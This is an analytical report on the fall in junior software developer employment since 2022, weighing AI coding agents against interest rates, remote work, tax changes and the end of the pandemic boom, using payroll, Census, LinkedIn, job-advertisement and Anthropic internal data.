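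All these measures give a whole occupation a single score, so they can show that software developers as a group do a lot of codified work, but not that a 23-year-old developer does more of it than a 45-year-old. That difference between age groups is a reasonable assumption.

The theory also applies to people who taught themselves. Much of what they study, such as online courses, documentation and Stack Overflow answers, is codified knowledge, and language models have learned from the same kind of material. Skipping a degree therefore doesn't protect anyone from competition with AI. Someone who has spent two years maintaining a program that other people use will have picked up some tacit knowledge, but that is the hardest kind to show on a résumé.

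### What happened when an AI company hired

The most detailed account of how this works inside one company also comes from Anthropic, in a study of its own staff, *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, October 2026). The study used employment records, logs of AI use, measures of output, surveys, internal messages, calendars, managers' hiring scorecards and 17 long interviews, according to the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 (*Anthropic发布内部就业报告*).

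Juniors' share of new technical hires has fallen from 27% to 9% since early 2025, and their share of all technical staff has fallen from 21% to 14% (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention*, Fortune). Advertised junior posts dropped sharply after December 2025.

These are shares of a growing total, because Anthropic tripled in size over the past year. If its technical departments also tripled, then for every 100 technical staff at the start, 21 of them junior, there are now 300, of whom 42 are junior. The number of juniors would have doubled even as their share fell steeply. This is only an illustration, since technical departments may have grown more slowly than the rest of the company. Likewise, if the company hired three times as many technical people as before, 9% of the new hires would be as many people as 27% of the old ones. At a company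 that had stayed the same size, the same change in shares would have meant far fewer juniors.

According to 华尔街见闻, talk of needing fewer juniors began in the core technical teams in January 2026, when heavy users of Claude found that they could hand it routine coding and bug-fixing. One interviewee recalled that demand for performance engineers, who make software run faster, changed almost overnight. In an internal survey that April, about a third of managers in machine learning and a fifth of managers in software engineering said they had cut hiring because of AI. Most managers did not report a cut, even though the company uses AI as heavily as any.

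Over the same months, the combined hours worked by AI agents grew, overtaking those of human staff in March 2026. By August, the agents that employees direct themselves were working six hours for every hour an employee worked, and 19 hours in the research departments. Commits (saved sets of changes to code) per engineer rose about fivefold in the months after December 2025.

People could not keep up with what their agents produced. Wilmers and colleagues call human attention the bottleneck and estimate that a non-technical employee would need half the working week just to read everything their agents write. In a session with Claude, the agent spends about 80% of the time waiting for a person to respond. Employees have turned to meta-work, such as building tools to monitor their agents, which grew from 10% to 22% of their sessions. Even technical staff who manage nobody spend 16% more time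 in meetings than they did a year ago.

In the invented example, the junior was expensive because a senior had to spend an hour explaining and checking the work. Anthropic's experience suggests that agents need that hour too. Juniors and agents then compete for the senior's limited time, and the senior will spend it on whichever produces more per minute. An agent answers quickly and needs no career development, while a junior may take a day over the same task. The junior will need less supervision next year, but a manager with a deadline next week can easily undervalue that.

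Hiring managers also now put more weight on autonomy and judgement, and less on technical knowledge and the ability to write code. In an interview quoted in The Decoder's *Anthropic doesn't need junior engineers anymore thanks to AI*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said the company hires more people with long experience because "the returns on intuition are much greater than before". An experienced researcher used to need a large team to run experiments, and now Claude does much of that work.

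### How far to trust Anthropic's account

Hours worked by agents and commits per engineer measure activity but not its value. The software engineer Lorin Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, points out that the economists never discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. If much of what the agents write goes unread, a sixfold ratio of hours could go with a fairly small gain in useful output. Hochstein also argues, from decades of research on automation in safety-critical systems, that automation tends to change people's work rather than simply reduce it. The rise in meta-work and meetings fits that view.

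The economists tried to isolate the effect of the tools by comparing 192 engineers who adopted agents with 74 who did not, according to *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), a Korean summary of the report. The adopters went on to write far more code, and engineers deleted or reversed code by agents no more often than code by people. But the economists acknowledge that engineers did not adopt agents at random times. Someone might start using an agent because they have been given a big project, in which case their output would have risen anyway.

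Anthropic is also famous and growing fast, so it can probably attract more experienced applicants than most companies can. It may now hire fewer juniors for that reason alone, and a comparison of shares over time can't separate this from the effect of AI. The managers' survey is better evidence because its questions were directly about AI, although managers at an AI company may be quick to credit AI.

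Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result. Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026), which covers earlier research by the company, notes that portraying its technology as revolutionary helps it attract users and investors. A report that agents now do the work of junior engineers comes close to advertising them. The timing is also relevant, because Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, about a month after the report, at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to Tangermann's *Anthropic Founders Are Cashing Out While the Stock Tanks* (2026).

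Still, Peter McCrory, an economist at the company who co-wrote the staffing report, concluded in July 2026 that AI had not yet had a significant effect on the American labour market (Fortune, 2026). A company that only wanted to impress investors would probably not have published that.

Anthropic's customers describe a milder version of what happened to its own staff. Its *Working with AI* (2026), based on interviews with people at 58 companies that use Claude, reports few layoffs but reduced hiring. These companies chose to buy the product, so they aren't a representative sample of employers. But the pattern matches American payroll records, which come from a source with no stake in Claude.

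### The case that juniors are now better value

Some employers think companies that have stopped hiring juniors are misreading the same trials. In the Copilot experiments, juniors took up the tool more readily and gained more from it. These employers reason that a beginner with a good agent might do what a mid-level developer did three years ago, at a beginner's salary.

Matt Garman, who runs Amazon's cloud computing business, made this argument in August 2025. He called replacing juniors with AI one of the dumbest ideas he had heard, because juniors are among the cheapest employees and the most eager users of AI tools, and because a company that stops hiring them will eventually run out of experienced people. In February 2026, IBM announced that it would triple its entry-level hiring in the United States that year. It had rewritten those jobs so that new developers would spend less time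 on routine coding and more with customers. IBM's announcement is a plan, and its actual hiring may differ. Both companies also sell AI services, so they have reasons to present AI as a tool that makes employees more valuable.

IBM's changes to the jobs matter more than the headline number. In the task account, a company that keeps giving juniors routine coding will need fewer of them as the tools improve. If it moves them to work the tools don't do well, such as finding out what a customer needs, its hiring no longer depends on the amount of routine coding. But that is a different job, and someone who spent two years teaching themselves to code may not be the obvious candidate.

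Some evidence suggests that people don't need deep expertise to use an agent well. Anthropic's economists studied seven months of sessions with its coding agent and found that people with more expertise in the subject succeeded more often, but the gap between intermediate and expert users was modest. If that holds generally, a company gains little by paying for an expert when someone at an intermediate level would do. This is a better argument for hiring people at an intermediate level than for hiring beginners, because a comparison of intermediate and expert users is little evidence of how well someone who has only just started would do.

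The argument for hiring juniors is strongest if they now take up less of senior engineers' time, and Anthropic's 2025 staff survey gives some evidence that they do. Engineers reported that people now went to Claude first with questions they used to ask colleagues, and one noted that junior staff came with questions less often. In the invented example, fewer questions would shorten the hour of supervision and make the junior the cheaper choice again. One senior engineer also said that the tools were making juniors more productive and bolder in the projects they took on.

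But supervisors have to check work as well as answer questions. Over half of the people in that survey said they could fully hand over no more than 20% of their work to Claude, and they preferred to hand over work that was easy to check. A security engineer described one of Claude's proposals as "really smart in the dangerous way", like something a very talented junior might suggest, and said it took experience to see the problem. A junior working with an agent could well accept that proposal, and a senior would then have to catch the mistake in code that neither of them had written.

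So whether juniors are good value depends a lot on how much harm mistakes do. A company that builds marketing websites can let a beginner and an agent work largely unsupervised, because somebody will notice a broken page and fix it in an hour. A bank that lets them change its payments system needs someone experienced to read every line. Juniors without much paid experience therefore probably have the best chance at companies where mistakes do little harm and are easy to see, and where there is more worth building than the staff can get through. Many of these are small companies, which are largely missing from both the payroll data and the technology hiring data.

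## How much of the fall is due to AI?

Several things that could have hurt junior hiring happened within a year of one another. The US Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, and a tax change that took effect the same year made software development more expensive. Technology companies were ending a pandemic hiring spree, and many of their staff still worked from home. ChatGPT came out in November 2022. A fall in junior employment that starts in late 2022 or 2023 fits any of these causes, so its timing alone is weak evidence of which one was responsible.

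Economists try to separate the possible causes by comparing occupations. The worst losses should be in occupations that usually shrink when rates rise if interest rates are the cause, and in occupations whose tasks AI can do if AI is the cause. But the same occupations are often highly exposed to several possible causes, and software development is highly exposed to most of them.

### The gap under each control

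Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared employment growth across about 600 occupations in their payroll data. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds grew 17.9 percentage points less in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI than in the least exposed fifth. (Their headline figure of 19% compares the top two fifths with the other three.) For 35- to 40-year-olds, employment grew 0.1 points more in the most exposed fifth.

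They then added controls, such as one for interest rates, which compares exposed and unexposed occupations whose employment is about equally sensitive to rates. If rates caused the gap, it should close in this comparison. The table gives the gap for 22- to 25-year-olds in percentage points, for companies with payroll records since 2018 and for a larger set with records since 2021.

| Control | Records since 2018 | Records since 2021 |
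|---|---|---|
| None | −17.9 | −19.3 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | −17.4 |
| Share of job advertisements offering remote work | −15.2 | −18.5 |
| Whether people can do the job from home | −17.3 | −17.1 |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9.1 | −5.9 |
| Interest rates, remote advertisements and degrees together | −8.0 | −5.1 |

The economists prefer the 2018 companies because their records show what was happening before the pandemic. The share of workers with a degree is the only factor that makes much difference in both columns. Accounting for it halves the gap for the 2018 companies to 9.1 points. It also makes the estimate less certain, with a margin of error that runs from about 19.5 points to slightly past zero.

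If the gap stays the same after controlling for a rival explanation, that explanation may be wrong, or the control may measure it poorly.

### Interest rates and the general hiring slump

When borrowing gets more expensive, companies that were expanding on borrowed or investors' money cut back, and it is easier to stop hiring than to dismiss people. In *Looking for the Ladder*, a paper from the Economic Innovation Group, an American research organisation, Google economists Zanna Iscenko and Fabien Curto Millet raise this objection to the payroll findings.

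Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested whether interest rates explain the employment gap between occupations more and less exposed to AI. They used other economists' estimates of how employment in each occupation had responded to past rate changes. Occupations less exposed to AI tend to respond more strongly to rates, as construction does. The rate rises should therefore, if anything, have hurt the less exposed occupations more, which is why accounting for them barely changes the gap, from 17.9 points to 17.8.

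But those estimates rest on data from before 2020 and mainly reflect industries that make physical goods. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) add in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, their reply to critics, that the estimates aren't specific to young workers and have less occupational detail than the AI ratings. A startup that needs new investors every 18 months could be far more sensitive to interest rates than older data on its occupations suggest, so the unchanged gap is weaker evidence than it appears.

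*You're (not) Hired* (Tucker, 2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, uses records that link employers to their employees to track the employment of 22- to 24-year-olds by industry and state. In the fifth of industry and state combinations most exposed to AI, their employment fell by 12% over the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, while it held steady in less exposed industries. Tucker estimates that industries exposed to AI were not especially sensitive on average to unexpected changes in monetary policy, but that such changes up to 2023 could account for up to a quarter of the fall relative to less exposed industries by mid-2025.

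A quarter of 12% is 3 percentage points, so at least 9 points have some other cause, which could be AI or any of the other rival explanations. Tucker also found no sign that monetary policy could explain how quickly hiring dropped. But the data are sorted by industry, not occupation, so a software company's young salespeople are counted with its young developers.

A third study finds a much larger role for interest rates. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues, 2026) uses monthly unemployment insurance claims to estimate the risk of unemployment in 22 broad occupational groups. Workers in AI-exposed groups normally have a much lower risk than others, and that advantage shrank as interest rates rose. AI exposure seemed to have a large effect after ChatGPT's release when the model left out interest rates, but the effect disappeared once they were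 included.

This is a warning against treating ChatGPT's release as a clean experiment, but it is less convincing as evidence that interest rates reduced junior hiring. American rates were close to zero until March 2022 and high for the next few years, so "high interest rates" and "after ChatGPT" cover nearly the same months in these data, and a statistical model can't easily separate their effects. Unemployment claims also count people who have lost jobs. Graduates who never got a first job usually can't claim, and the payroll data show that young workers were hurt through reduced hiring.

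Interest rates are a weaker explanation for what happened next. Rates stopped rising and then fell, but the gap in the payroll data kept widening through June 2026.

A broader version of the argument blames weak hiring across the whole economy. *Class of 2026*, from the Economic Policy Institute, an American think tank, calls a depressed hiring rate a major cause of young graduates' difficulties. A general hiring slump could even reduce young workers' employment more in AI-exposed jobs than in others. People usually enter AI-exposed jobs at 22 or later, after university, so the number of 22- to 25-year-olds in them depends heavily on new hiring, whereas many cooks and warehouse workers of that age started at 18. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a similar gap among 18- to 21-year-olds and in occupations that don't need a degree, where the difference in starting age matters less. The slump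 probably made things worse for all beginners but didn't cause most of the gap.

### The end of the pandemic boom

In the payroll data, employment of young workers in the most exposed occupations rose by about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed between 2018–2019 and mid-2020. Relative employment has since fallen by about 30 points. The fall had erased the pandemic gain by November 2022, and the other 17 or so points took relative employment well below its pre-pandemic level.

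The end of the boom explains much of the fall up to late 2022, but the 17.9-point gap in the table covers only the period after that. Over-hiring during the boom could still explain part of that gap. A company that hired too many people in 2021 might not need another beginner for years, especially since few of those people have been leaving. The comparison covers all exposed occupations, so it can't show how much over-hiring there was in software in particular.

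Crane and Soto (2026), in *AI and Coder Employment*, looked at software work directly. The two Federal Reserve economists used the same household survey that is too small to track young developers, but they included programmers of all ages to get a usable sample. They defined "coders" as people in occupations where programming is an important skill, which make up about 3.7% of American jobs. This group includes system administrators and some scientists as well as software developers.

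In industries where at least a tenth of the workforce are coders, employment grew by 3.8% a year before the pandemic and 4.7% a year during it, then shrank by about 1% a year after ChatGPT came out. By mid-2025, employment was almost exactly what Crane and Soto would have predicted from growth before the pandemic. The slowdown of the software business as a whole therefore looks much like a return to trend.

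They then asked whether coders had become a smaller share of the workforce within their industries. Suppose a bank has 1,000 employees, 100 of them coders, and grows to 1,100. With the same mix of jobs, it would have 110 coders. If it has only 104, something has affected coders in particular, since interest rates or weak demand for banking should affect the whole bank. Crane and Soto did this calculation for every industry, added up the results and compared the total with the actual number of coders.

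Coder employment grew by 4.9% a year before ChatGPT and by about 1% a year afterwards, a slowdown of 3.9 percentage points. Slower growth in the industries that employ coders accounts for only about 0.7 of those points, and the other 3.2 are specific to coders. The economists roughly estimate that the United States would otherwise have had about 500,000 more coding jobs after three years. They don't treat these as jobs AI destroyed, because many of the people concerned will have found work in other occupations.

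Some of those 3.2 points could be due to causes other than AI. If companies over-hired developers more than accountants in 2021, the correction would also look specific to coders. Coders were already falling behind by about 1% a year before ChatGPT. When Crane and Soto made their group of coders a quarter larger or smaller, most estimates stayed negative, but about half were no longer statistically significant.

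### The 2022 tax change

Until 2022, American companies could deduct all their research and development spending from their taxable income in the year they spent the money. For tax purposes, this spending usually included developers' salaries. From 2022, a 2017 law required companies to spread the deduction for domestic work over five years.

In a simplified case, a company earns $1 million from its software and pays its developers $900,000, leaving a profit of $100,000. Under the old rule it owed 21% of that, or $21,000. If it can deduct only a fifth of the salaries in the first year, it owes tax on $820,000, which comes to about $172,000, more than its profit. The company gets the rest of the deductions over the next four years, so the change mainly hurts cash flow, especially at young, growing companies.

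Crane and Soto report that studies disagree about whether companies cut research spending in response to the tax change. One found a reduction, while another, which covered more companies over a longer period, found no reduction in research done in-house. Brynjolfsson and colleagues point out that the gap for young workers hardly changes when technology companies are excluded. That rules out the tax change as an explanation for receptionists and accountants, but not for developers. Crane and Soto's more relevant result is that coders fell behind by 3.0 percentage points a year even in industries that employ few of them, where the tax change probably matters less.

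The tax change also gives companies no direct reason to prefer experienced developers, because it applies to every dollar of salary. A company short of cash might freeze hiring, which would hit beginners first, but that would better explain a temporary shortage of junior jobs than a gap that was still widening in 2026.

### Remote work

Remote work is a stronger alternative explanation, because it gives employers a reason to avoid juniors in particular. In the invented example from the last section, a junior was worth hiring only if a senior could explain and check the work quickly. Both probably take longer by message and video call. Juniors may also learn more slowly at home, so the company waits longer for them to become experienced. *The Broken Ladder* (Lambert and Schindler, 2026) cites research by Emanuel et al., which found that engineers who worked near their colleagues received 18.3%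 more feedback, and that younger engineers and newer staff gained most.

Lambert and Schindler tested the idea with records, mostly from LinkedIn profiles, of 243 million new hires in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia between 2017 and 2025. They scored each occupation on its AI exposure, using the same ratings as the payroll study, and on the share of its job advertisements in 2021 and 2022 that offered at least some remote work. The two rankings are very similar, with a correlation of 0.77 where 1 would mean the same order, and software developers are near the top of both.

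When Lambert and Schindler looked at the AI exposure and remote work scores separately, the junior share of new hires fell 1.34 points more in occupations one standard deviation (a typical distance) above the average for AI exposure. For remote work, the difference was 1.69 points. When they put both scores in the same model, the remote work effect was still 1.42 points, but the AI effect shrank to 0.41.

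Lambert and Schindler also checked what companies had actually done. Companies that advertised remote or hybrid jobs in 2021 and 2022 later reduced the junior share of their hires by about a percentage point more than similar companies that didn't. The researchers had no equally direct measure of companies' AI use, so they couldn't run the same check for AI.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues ran the same model on their payroll data and got the opposite result. By 2025, the AI effect was 1.06 points on its own and 1.52 points when the model also included remote work, while the remote work effect disappeared. They attribute the disagreement to differences between the data sets, including how each study identifies juniors. The payroll study uses age, while the LinkedIn data use job titles and career histories, which should also pick up older beginners. The payroll estimates are also noisy, because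 the AI effect moved by 0.59 points between 2018 and 2019, before the spread of either AI tools or remote work.

Neither data set is clearly better, so it is fair to treat the question as unresolved for occupations in general. This method may not be able to settle it for software developers, because it depends on occupations with high exposure of one kind and low exposure of the other, and developers have high exposure of both kinds.

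Timing is also a problem for the remote work explanation. Offices emptied in 2020, but the junior share of hires did not turn down until late 2022. Lambert and Schindler suggest that companies adjusted their hiring only once emergency remote work had become permanent. Remote work and AI may also combine to reduce junior hiring. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite evidence that companies which adopted remote work were later more likely to adopt generative AI. A manager who already assigns work through written instructions can presumably assign it to an AI agent just as easily.

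### Weaker schooling, or AI doing what schools teach

People aged 22 to 25 in 2024 had spent part of school or university during the pandemic. If they learned less, employers would have reason to prefer older applicants, and the effect would be largest in graduate jobs, which tend to be exposed to AI.

The control that halves the gap is the share of workers in each occupation who had a degree in 2017. It doesn't measure what anybody learned, and it would pick up anything that has happened to graduate jobs since then. As with the test of codified knowledge, the result can be read in two ways.

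If employers have stopped hiring young graduates because the pandemic left them less prepared, AI-exposed occupations would lose juniors simply because they hire many graduates. Education would then be a confounder, a separate cause that is correlated with AI exposure, and the 9.1-point estimate would be closer to the truth.

If AI replaces what people learn on a degree course, it affects hiring through education. Controlling for education then removes part of AI's effect, and the 17.9-point estimate would be closer to the true effect.

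It is hard to decide between these explanations using the payroll data, because there are so few occupations to compare. No occupation in the least exposed fifth has a graduate share above 35%, so the data contain no graduate job with very little exposure to AI.

In occupations where fewer than 30% of workers have degrees, young people still lost ground in the jobs most exposed to AI while the least exposed jobs grew, and the gap was visible up to age 30. Poorly taught graduates can't be the main reason for that. In occupations where more than 70% have degrees, employment of young people fell overall, with only a modest difference between more and less exposed occupations. Software development very likely belongs to this second group, so its losses look less distinctive than the 17.9-point gap implies. This is partly because nearly all the graduate occupations it is compared with also have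 some exposure to AI.

Frank and colleagues found evidence against the idea that AI has made a degree less useful. They used millions of university syllabuses to estimate how much graduates' coursework overlaps with what language models can do. After ChatGPT came out, graduates whose coursework overlapped more found their first job faster, and they earned more if that job was in an occupation highly exposed to AI. If AI were replacing what those courses teach, the opposite should have happened. But the analysis leaves out anyone who had not found a job within three years, and it can't be used to tell how many jobs were available.

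### Did the fall start too early?

Frank and colleagues also challenge the timing. The risk of unemployment in AI-exposed occupations began rising in early 2022, months before ChatGPT, and then levelled off. In more than 10 million LinkedIn profiles, graduates from 2021 onwards entered AI-exposed jobs at lower rates than earlier classes, and those gaps also opened before ChatGPT. GitHub Copilot became publicly available in June 2022, but it was a tool for programmers, and unemployment risk also rose for office staff and engineers.

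At the largest technology companies, most of the fall in graduate hiring since 2019 happened before AI tools could do much programming.

In their February 2026 reply, Brynjolfsson and colleagues accept much of this. They compared young workers in exposed occupations with other workers at the same company in the same month, which removes the effect of anything that hit the whole company, such as a funding problem or a hiring freeze. In this comparison, the decline among young workers becomes noticeable only in 2024. They concluded that other factors probably caused at least part of the earlier fall, and described the decline for young software developers as "a consequence of various factors".

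AI is a more plausible cause if the fall began in 2024, since the tools were better by then and companies had had time to try them. Crane and Soto's data, which come from a different source, also show a 2024 start, with the number of coders falling clearly behind the rest of their industries only in the middle of that year. Their formal test for a change in trend put it in June 2022, but they suspect the test didn't separate the end of the pandemic from what came later.

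The estimate behind the Stanford economists' reply has since become less secure. In August 2025, the within-company comparison showed a fall of about 11% in the most exposed fifth of occupations, which includes software developers. The same comparison with newer data, in the August 2026 revision, shows a fall of about 5%, which is not statistically different from zero. The economists found that this estimate was the most sensitive to how they prepared the data. The estimate for the next most exposed fifth has held up, at about 10% in the first version and 12% in the latest.

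Tucker disagrees about the timing. In the Census Bureau records, hiring of young workers in exposed industries dropped immediately after ChatGPT's release, although some evidence suggests that trends had shifted around the start of the pandemic. That was too early for companies to have replaced people with working tools. They might have hired less because they expected to need fewer people soon, and Crane and Soto note that this could be rational even before AI had saved a company any time. But Frank and colleagues cite an experiment that showed employers evidence of what AI can do. The employers decided that more white-collar work could be automated than they had thought, but they didn't change their hiring plans.

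Companies may have cut junior hiring in anticipation of AI, but there is little direct evidence that they did. Other causes probably explain most of the fall before 2024.

### Where people hand work over to AI

If AI is responsible for some of the gap, the losses should be largest where people use it to do a task for them. Young workers did lose ground in occupations where people mainly use Claude for automation. Brynjolfsson and colleagues separated automation from other kinds of use by putting three measures in the same model: how much people use Claude for an occupation's tasks, and the shares of that use that are automation and complementary.

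For 22- to 25-year-olds, only automation was linked to employment, which was 9.8% lower for each standard deviation increase in automation. The difference was 3.6% for workers aged 26 to 30, 1.7% for those aged 31 to 34, and under 1% for those over 40. Complementary use was linked to slightly higher employment for workers over 40.

The economists consider this their most direct evidence of how AI affects jobs, and they argue that interest rates, education and remote work don't predict it. They are right about the difference between automation and complementary use. The age pattern alone is weaker evidence, because remote work should also hurt the youngest workers most, and this model didn't control for it. Tasks that are easy to hand to Claude may also be easy to do from home or send abroad, because someone can describe them fully in writing.

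The payroll data also show that employment of young people in the most exposed occupations fell by about 19% in the American states that use Claude most, and fell least in the states that use it least. But the states that use Claude heavily probably also have large technology industries, so the end of the pandemic boom would have hurt them most as well.

### Companies that adopted AI and companies that did not

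All the evidence so far depends on scoring occupations. Another approach, called difference-in-differences, compares companies that adopted AI with companies that didn't. Suppose each adopter went from 100 juniors to 90, while each of the other companies went from 100 to 98. The loss of two that both groups share may be due to the economy, and the adopters' extra loss of eight is the estimated effect of AI.

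Seyed Hosseini Maasoum and Guy Lichtinger used this method in the United States. As Lambert and Schindler describe it, they counted a company as an adopter if it had advertised for people to integrate generative AI into its work, and followed its staff through résumés. Junior employment fell at adopters because they slowed hiring, not because more juniors left or were promoted. This agrees with the payroll data, and the method cancels out any hiring slump common to all companies.

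Companies don't adopt AI at random, though. Brynjolfsson and colleagues summarise a 2026 paper by Bharat Chandar and Bouke Klein Teeselink on the problems this causes. A company that over-hired in 2021 might advertise for AI specialists to cut costs, but it would have hired fewer juniors even without AI. Adoption is also measured poorly, since a company whose developers all use AI would count as a non-adopter if it had no specialist to introduce it.

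A less obvious problem is that AI adoption can affect hiring at companies that don't adopt it. Suppose each adopter goes from 100 juniors to 92 because of AI, and the eight it turns away all find jobs at a non-adopter, which goes from 100 to 108. The method would give an estimated loss of 16 juniors per adopter, although the total number of junior jobs hasn't changed. Some of the adopters' decline may be juniors moving to different employers. Also, not every study of this kind finds a decline. Frank and colleagues cite an analysis of job advertisements that found no reduction in hiring where AI adoption was highest.

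Humlum and Vestergaard's Danish study is also based on adoption. It linked surveys about who uses AI at work to government records and found minimal effects on earnings and hours. According to Frank and colleagues, a second round of Danish data has strengthened the result. Nearly everyone in workplaces that support chatbots now uses them, with no measurable effect on earnings. Users earn more than non-users, but they already did before ChatGPT came out, so simply comparing the two groups would be misleading.

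The Danish studies therefore deal with the adoption problem better than most. They make a large, general effect of AI on workers' pay unlikely, but they can't rule out a fall in junior hiring.

Klein Teeselink's British study, which found a decline in junior employment, compares companies and occupations by their exposure to AI rather than their adoption of it, so remote work could be a confounder there too. But in one of Lambert and Schindler's two comparisons for Britain, AI exposure was still associated with a lower junior share of hires after they accounted for remote work. This was their only country result in which AI exposure and remote work both clearly mattered.

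### A range for software developers

None of these studies separates AI from the other causes for developers aged 22 to 25, whose employment fell by roughly a fifth between late 2022 and September 2025. Any range for AI's share of that fall has to combine results about other groups.

In the payroll data, after controlling for interest rates, remote work and education, 45% of the gap remains for companies with records since 2018 and 26% for those with records since 2021. If the same proportions applied to young developers, AI would account for roughly 5 to 9 points of a 20-point fall.

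In Crane and Soto's figures, employment among coders of all ages was about 9% lower after three years than if it had grown in line with their industries. This loss is specific to coders, but over-hiring of developers, the tax change and remote work contributed to it along with AI. Juniors have lost more than the average coder, so AI's effect on them could be larger than on coders as a whole.

A reasonable estimate is that AI caused between a quarter and a half of the fall in young developers' employment up to 2025. This is a judgement, and the evidence allows for figures well outside that range. The share could be close to zero if Lambert and Schindler are right about remote work, because the margins of error on the smaller payroll estimates include zero. It could be well over half if education is mostly a channel for AI's effect.

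AI's share of the fall has probably grown over time. In 2022 and 2023, rising interest rates and the end of the pandemic boom were enough to explain most of the fall for junior developers, and AI coding tools were weak. Since 2024, interest rates have come down, coding agents have taken over whole tasks, and the gap for young workers in AI-exposed occupations has kept widening.

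## What do job advertisements now ask of juniors?

Payroll records show whom companies hired, but not the skills and years of experience they asked for. Job advertisements list those requirements, though they are a less reliable count of jobs.

*Generative AI and the Redefinition of Entry-Level Software Work* (Westby, Modestino and Cheng, Northeastern University, 2026) covers 5.7 million American advertisements for software developers, posted between January 2019 and March 2025. The data come from Lightcast, a company that collects advertisements from more than 50,000 online sources and removes duplicates. The researchers count an advertisement as junior if it asks for three years of experience or fewer, and as senior if it asks for four or more. This definition of junior is broad, since it includes advertisements that ask for one to three years of experience, which someone who has never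 had a programming job doesn't have.

### Junior advertisements fell faster than senior ones

The main comparison covers the twelve months before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. It is a difference-in-differences design with senior advertisements as the comparison group. The researchers sorted advertisements by job title, metropolitan area and month, counted the junior and senior ones in each combination, and fitted

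$$\ln V=\alpha+\delta\,\text{Junior}+\theta\,(\text{After}\times\text{Junior})+\text{controls}$$

Here $V$ is the number of advertisements, Junior is 1 for junior advertisements and 0 for senior ones, and After is 1 from November 2022 on. The coefficient $\theta$ measures the change in junior advertisements relative to senior ones. The estimate is −0.151, a relative fall of about 14% ($e^{-0.151}\approx 0.86$). Other versions of the model give a fall of up to 15%.

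This figure measures how far junior advertisements fell relative to senior ones, not their total fall. If senior advertisements drop from 100 to 50 and junior ones from 100 to 43, the relative fall is 14%, but more than half of the junior advertisements have gone. The actual pattern was similar. The main sample contains 45,473 advertisements for October 2022 and 18,923 for October 2023, and the percentages given for each group suggest that junior advertisements fell by about 70% and senior ones by about 57%. The true falls were probably smaller, because the sample leaves out any combination of title and area with fewer than five advertisements, so a title that goes from six to four in one city is counted as falling to zero.

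The share of advertisements that don't state any required years of experience rose from 30.2% to 34.6% between those two months, while the junior share fell from 20.2% to 14.5% and the senior share rose from 49.6% to 50.9%. So most of the share that junior advertisements lost went to advertisements with no stated requirement. If an employer used to write "two years" and now gives no number, the count of junior advertisements would fall by one, even if the job hadn't changed.

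Westby and colleagues checked for this by training a statistical model to guess, from the skills, pay, title and employer, whether an advertisement without a number was junior or senior. When they added these guesses to the counts, the shift towards senior advertisements was no smaller and began at the same time. The model got 74% of its test cases right, where random guessing would get about half, so the check is useful but rough.

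Junior advertisements fell by about 20% relative to senior ones at the largest fifth of companies, measured by number of advertisements, and by about 13% at the rest. The fall was also somewhat larger in the biggest metropolitan areas. Beginners looking at smaller employers outside the largest cities would therefore have seen less of a change, though the largest fifth of companies post about 80% of the advertisements.

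### Other computing jobs and mechanical engineers

The researchers compared developers with all other computing and mathematical occupations to check whether junior jobs were disappearing across the technology sector for reasons unrelated to AI writing code. They found that junior advertisements for developers fell by a further 11% to 13%.

The further fall for developers comes on top of a fall in the other occupations, where the same model shows that junior advertisements fell by about 14% relative to senior ones. If both results are right, the total fall for developers is about 25%, which doesn't match the 14% from the main comparison. Junior advertisements do seem to have fallen more for developers than for other computing staff, but the size of the difference is uncertain, and much of the fall was shared across computing jobs. AI could still have caused the shared part, since people in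 many computing jobs write code.

They also looked at mechanical engineers, who have similar education and pay but do more hands-on work that AI can't take over. They found no clear break in the balance of junior and senior advertisements around November 2022, though the monthly estimates vary enough to hide a modest fall. Engineers who test physical machines are also less likely to work from home, and their employers had no pandemic software boom to recover from. The result therefore counts against a general collapse in junior hiring, but it doesn't distinguish the effect of AI from the other causes in the last section.

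The fall among developers also began almost as soon as ChatGPT came out, which raises the same doubt about timing as the Census Bureau records did.

### More years for the same job title

The average experience that developer advertisements asked for rose from 5.30 years in the third quarter of 2022 to 5.64 years a year later. An average like this can rise in two ways. Employers might advertise more senior titles, such as "lead software engineer", or they might ask for more years under the same title. The researchers separated these with a *shift-share* calculation. The average is

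$$E=\sum_i s_i\,e_i$$

where $s_i$ is the share of advertisements with job title $i$ and $e_i$ is the average number of years those advertisements ask for. The part of the change that comes from higher requirements within titles keeps the shares fixed, and the part that comes from a different mix of titles keeps the requirements fixed:

$$\text{within}=\sum_i s_i^{\text{before}}\,(e_i^{\text{after}}-e_i^{\text{before}})\qquad \text{mix}=\sum_i (s_i^{\text{after}}-s_i^{\text{before}})\,e_i^{\text{before}}$$

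Suppose there are only two titles. "Software engineer" makes up 60% of advertisements and asks for 4 years of experience, and "lead engineer" makes up 40% and asks for 8, so the average is 5.6. A year later, software engineers make up 55% and need 4.5 years, while lead engineers make up 45% and still need 8, so the average is 6.075. With the old shares and the new requirements it would have been 5.9, so the higher requirement for software engineers added 0.3 years. With the new shares and the old requirements it would have been 5.8, so the change in shares added 0.2. Together these are slightly more than the actual rise of 0.475, because the title that became more demanding also became less common.

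In the real data, changes within titles added about 0.35 years to the experience required, and changes in the mix of titles added about 0.01. So almost all of the increase came from advertisements asking for more experience under the same title. Requirements rose a lot for "software engineer", a particularly flexible title that employers use for people at very different career stages.

This doesn't quite prove that individual employers raised their requirements. If startups that wanted two years of experience stopped advertising while banks that wanted five carried on, the average for "software engineer" would rise without any employer changing its advertisement. But the researchers also report figures for only those combinations of employer, title and area that appear both before and after ChatGPT's release. In that sample the junior share fell from 21.7% to 14.7%, slightly more than in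 the full sample, so a change in who was advertising is unlikely to be the main explanation.

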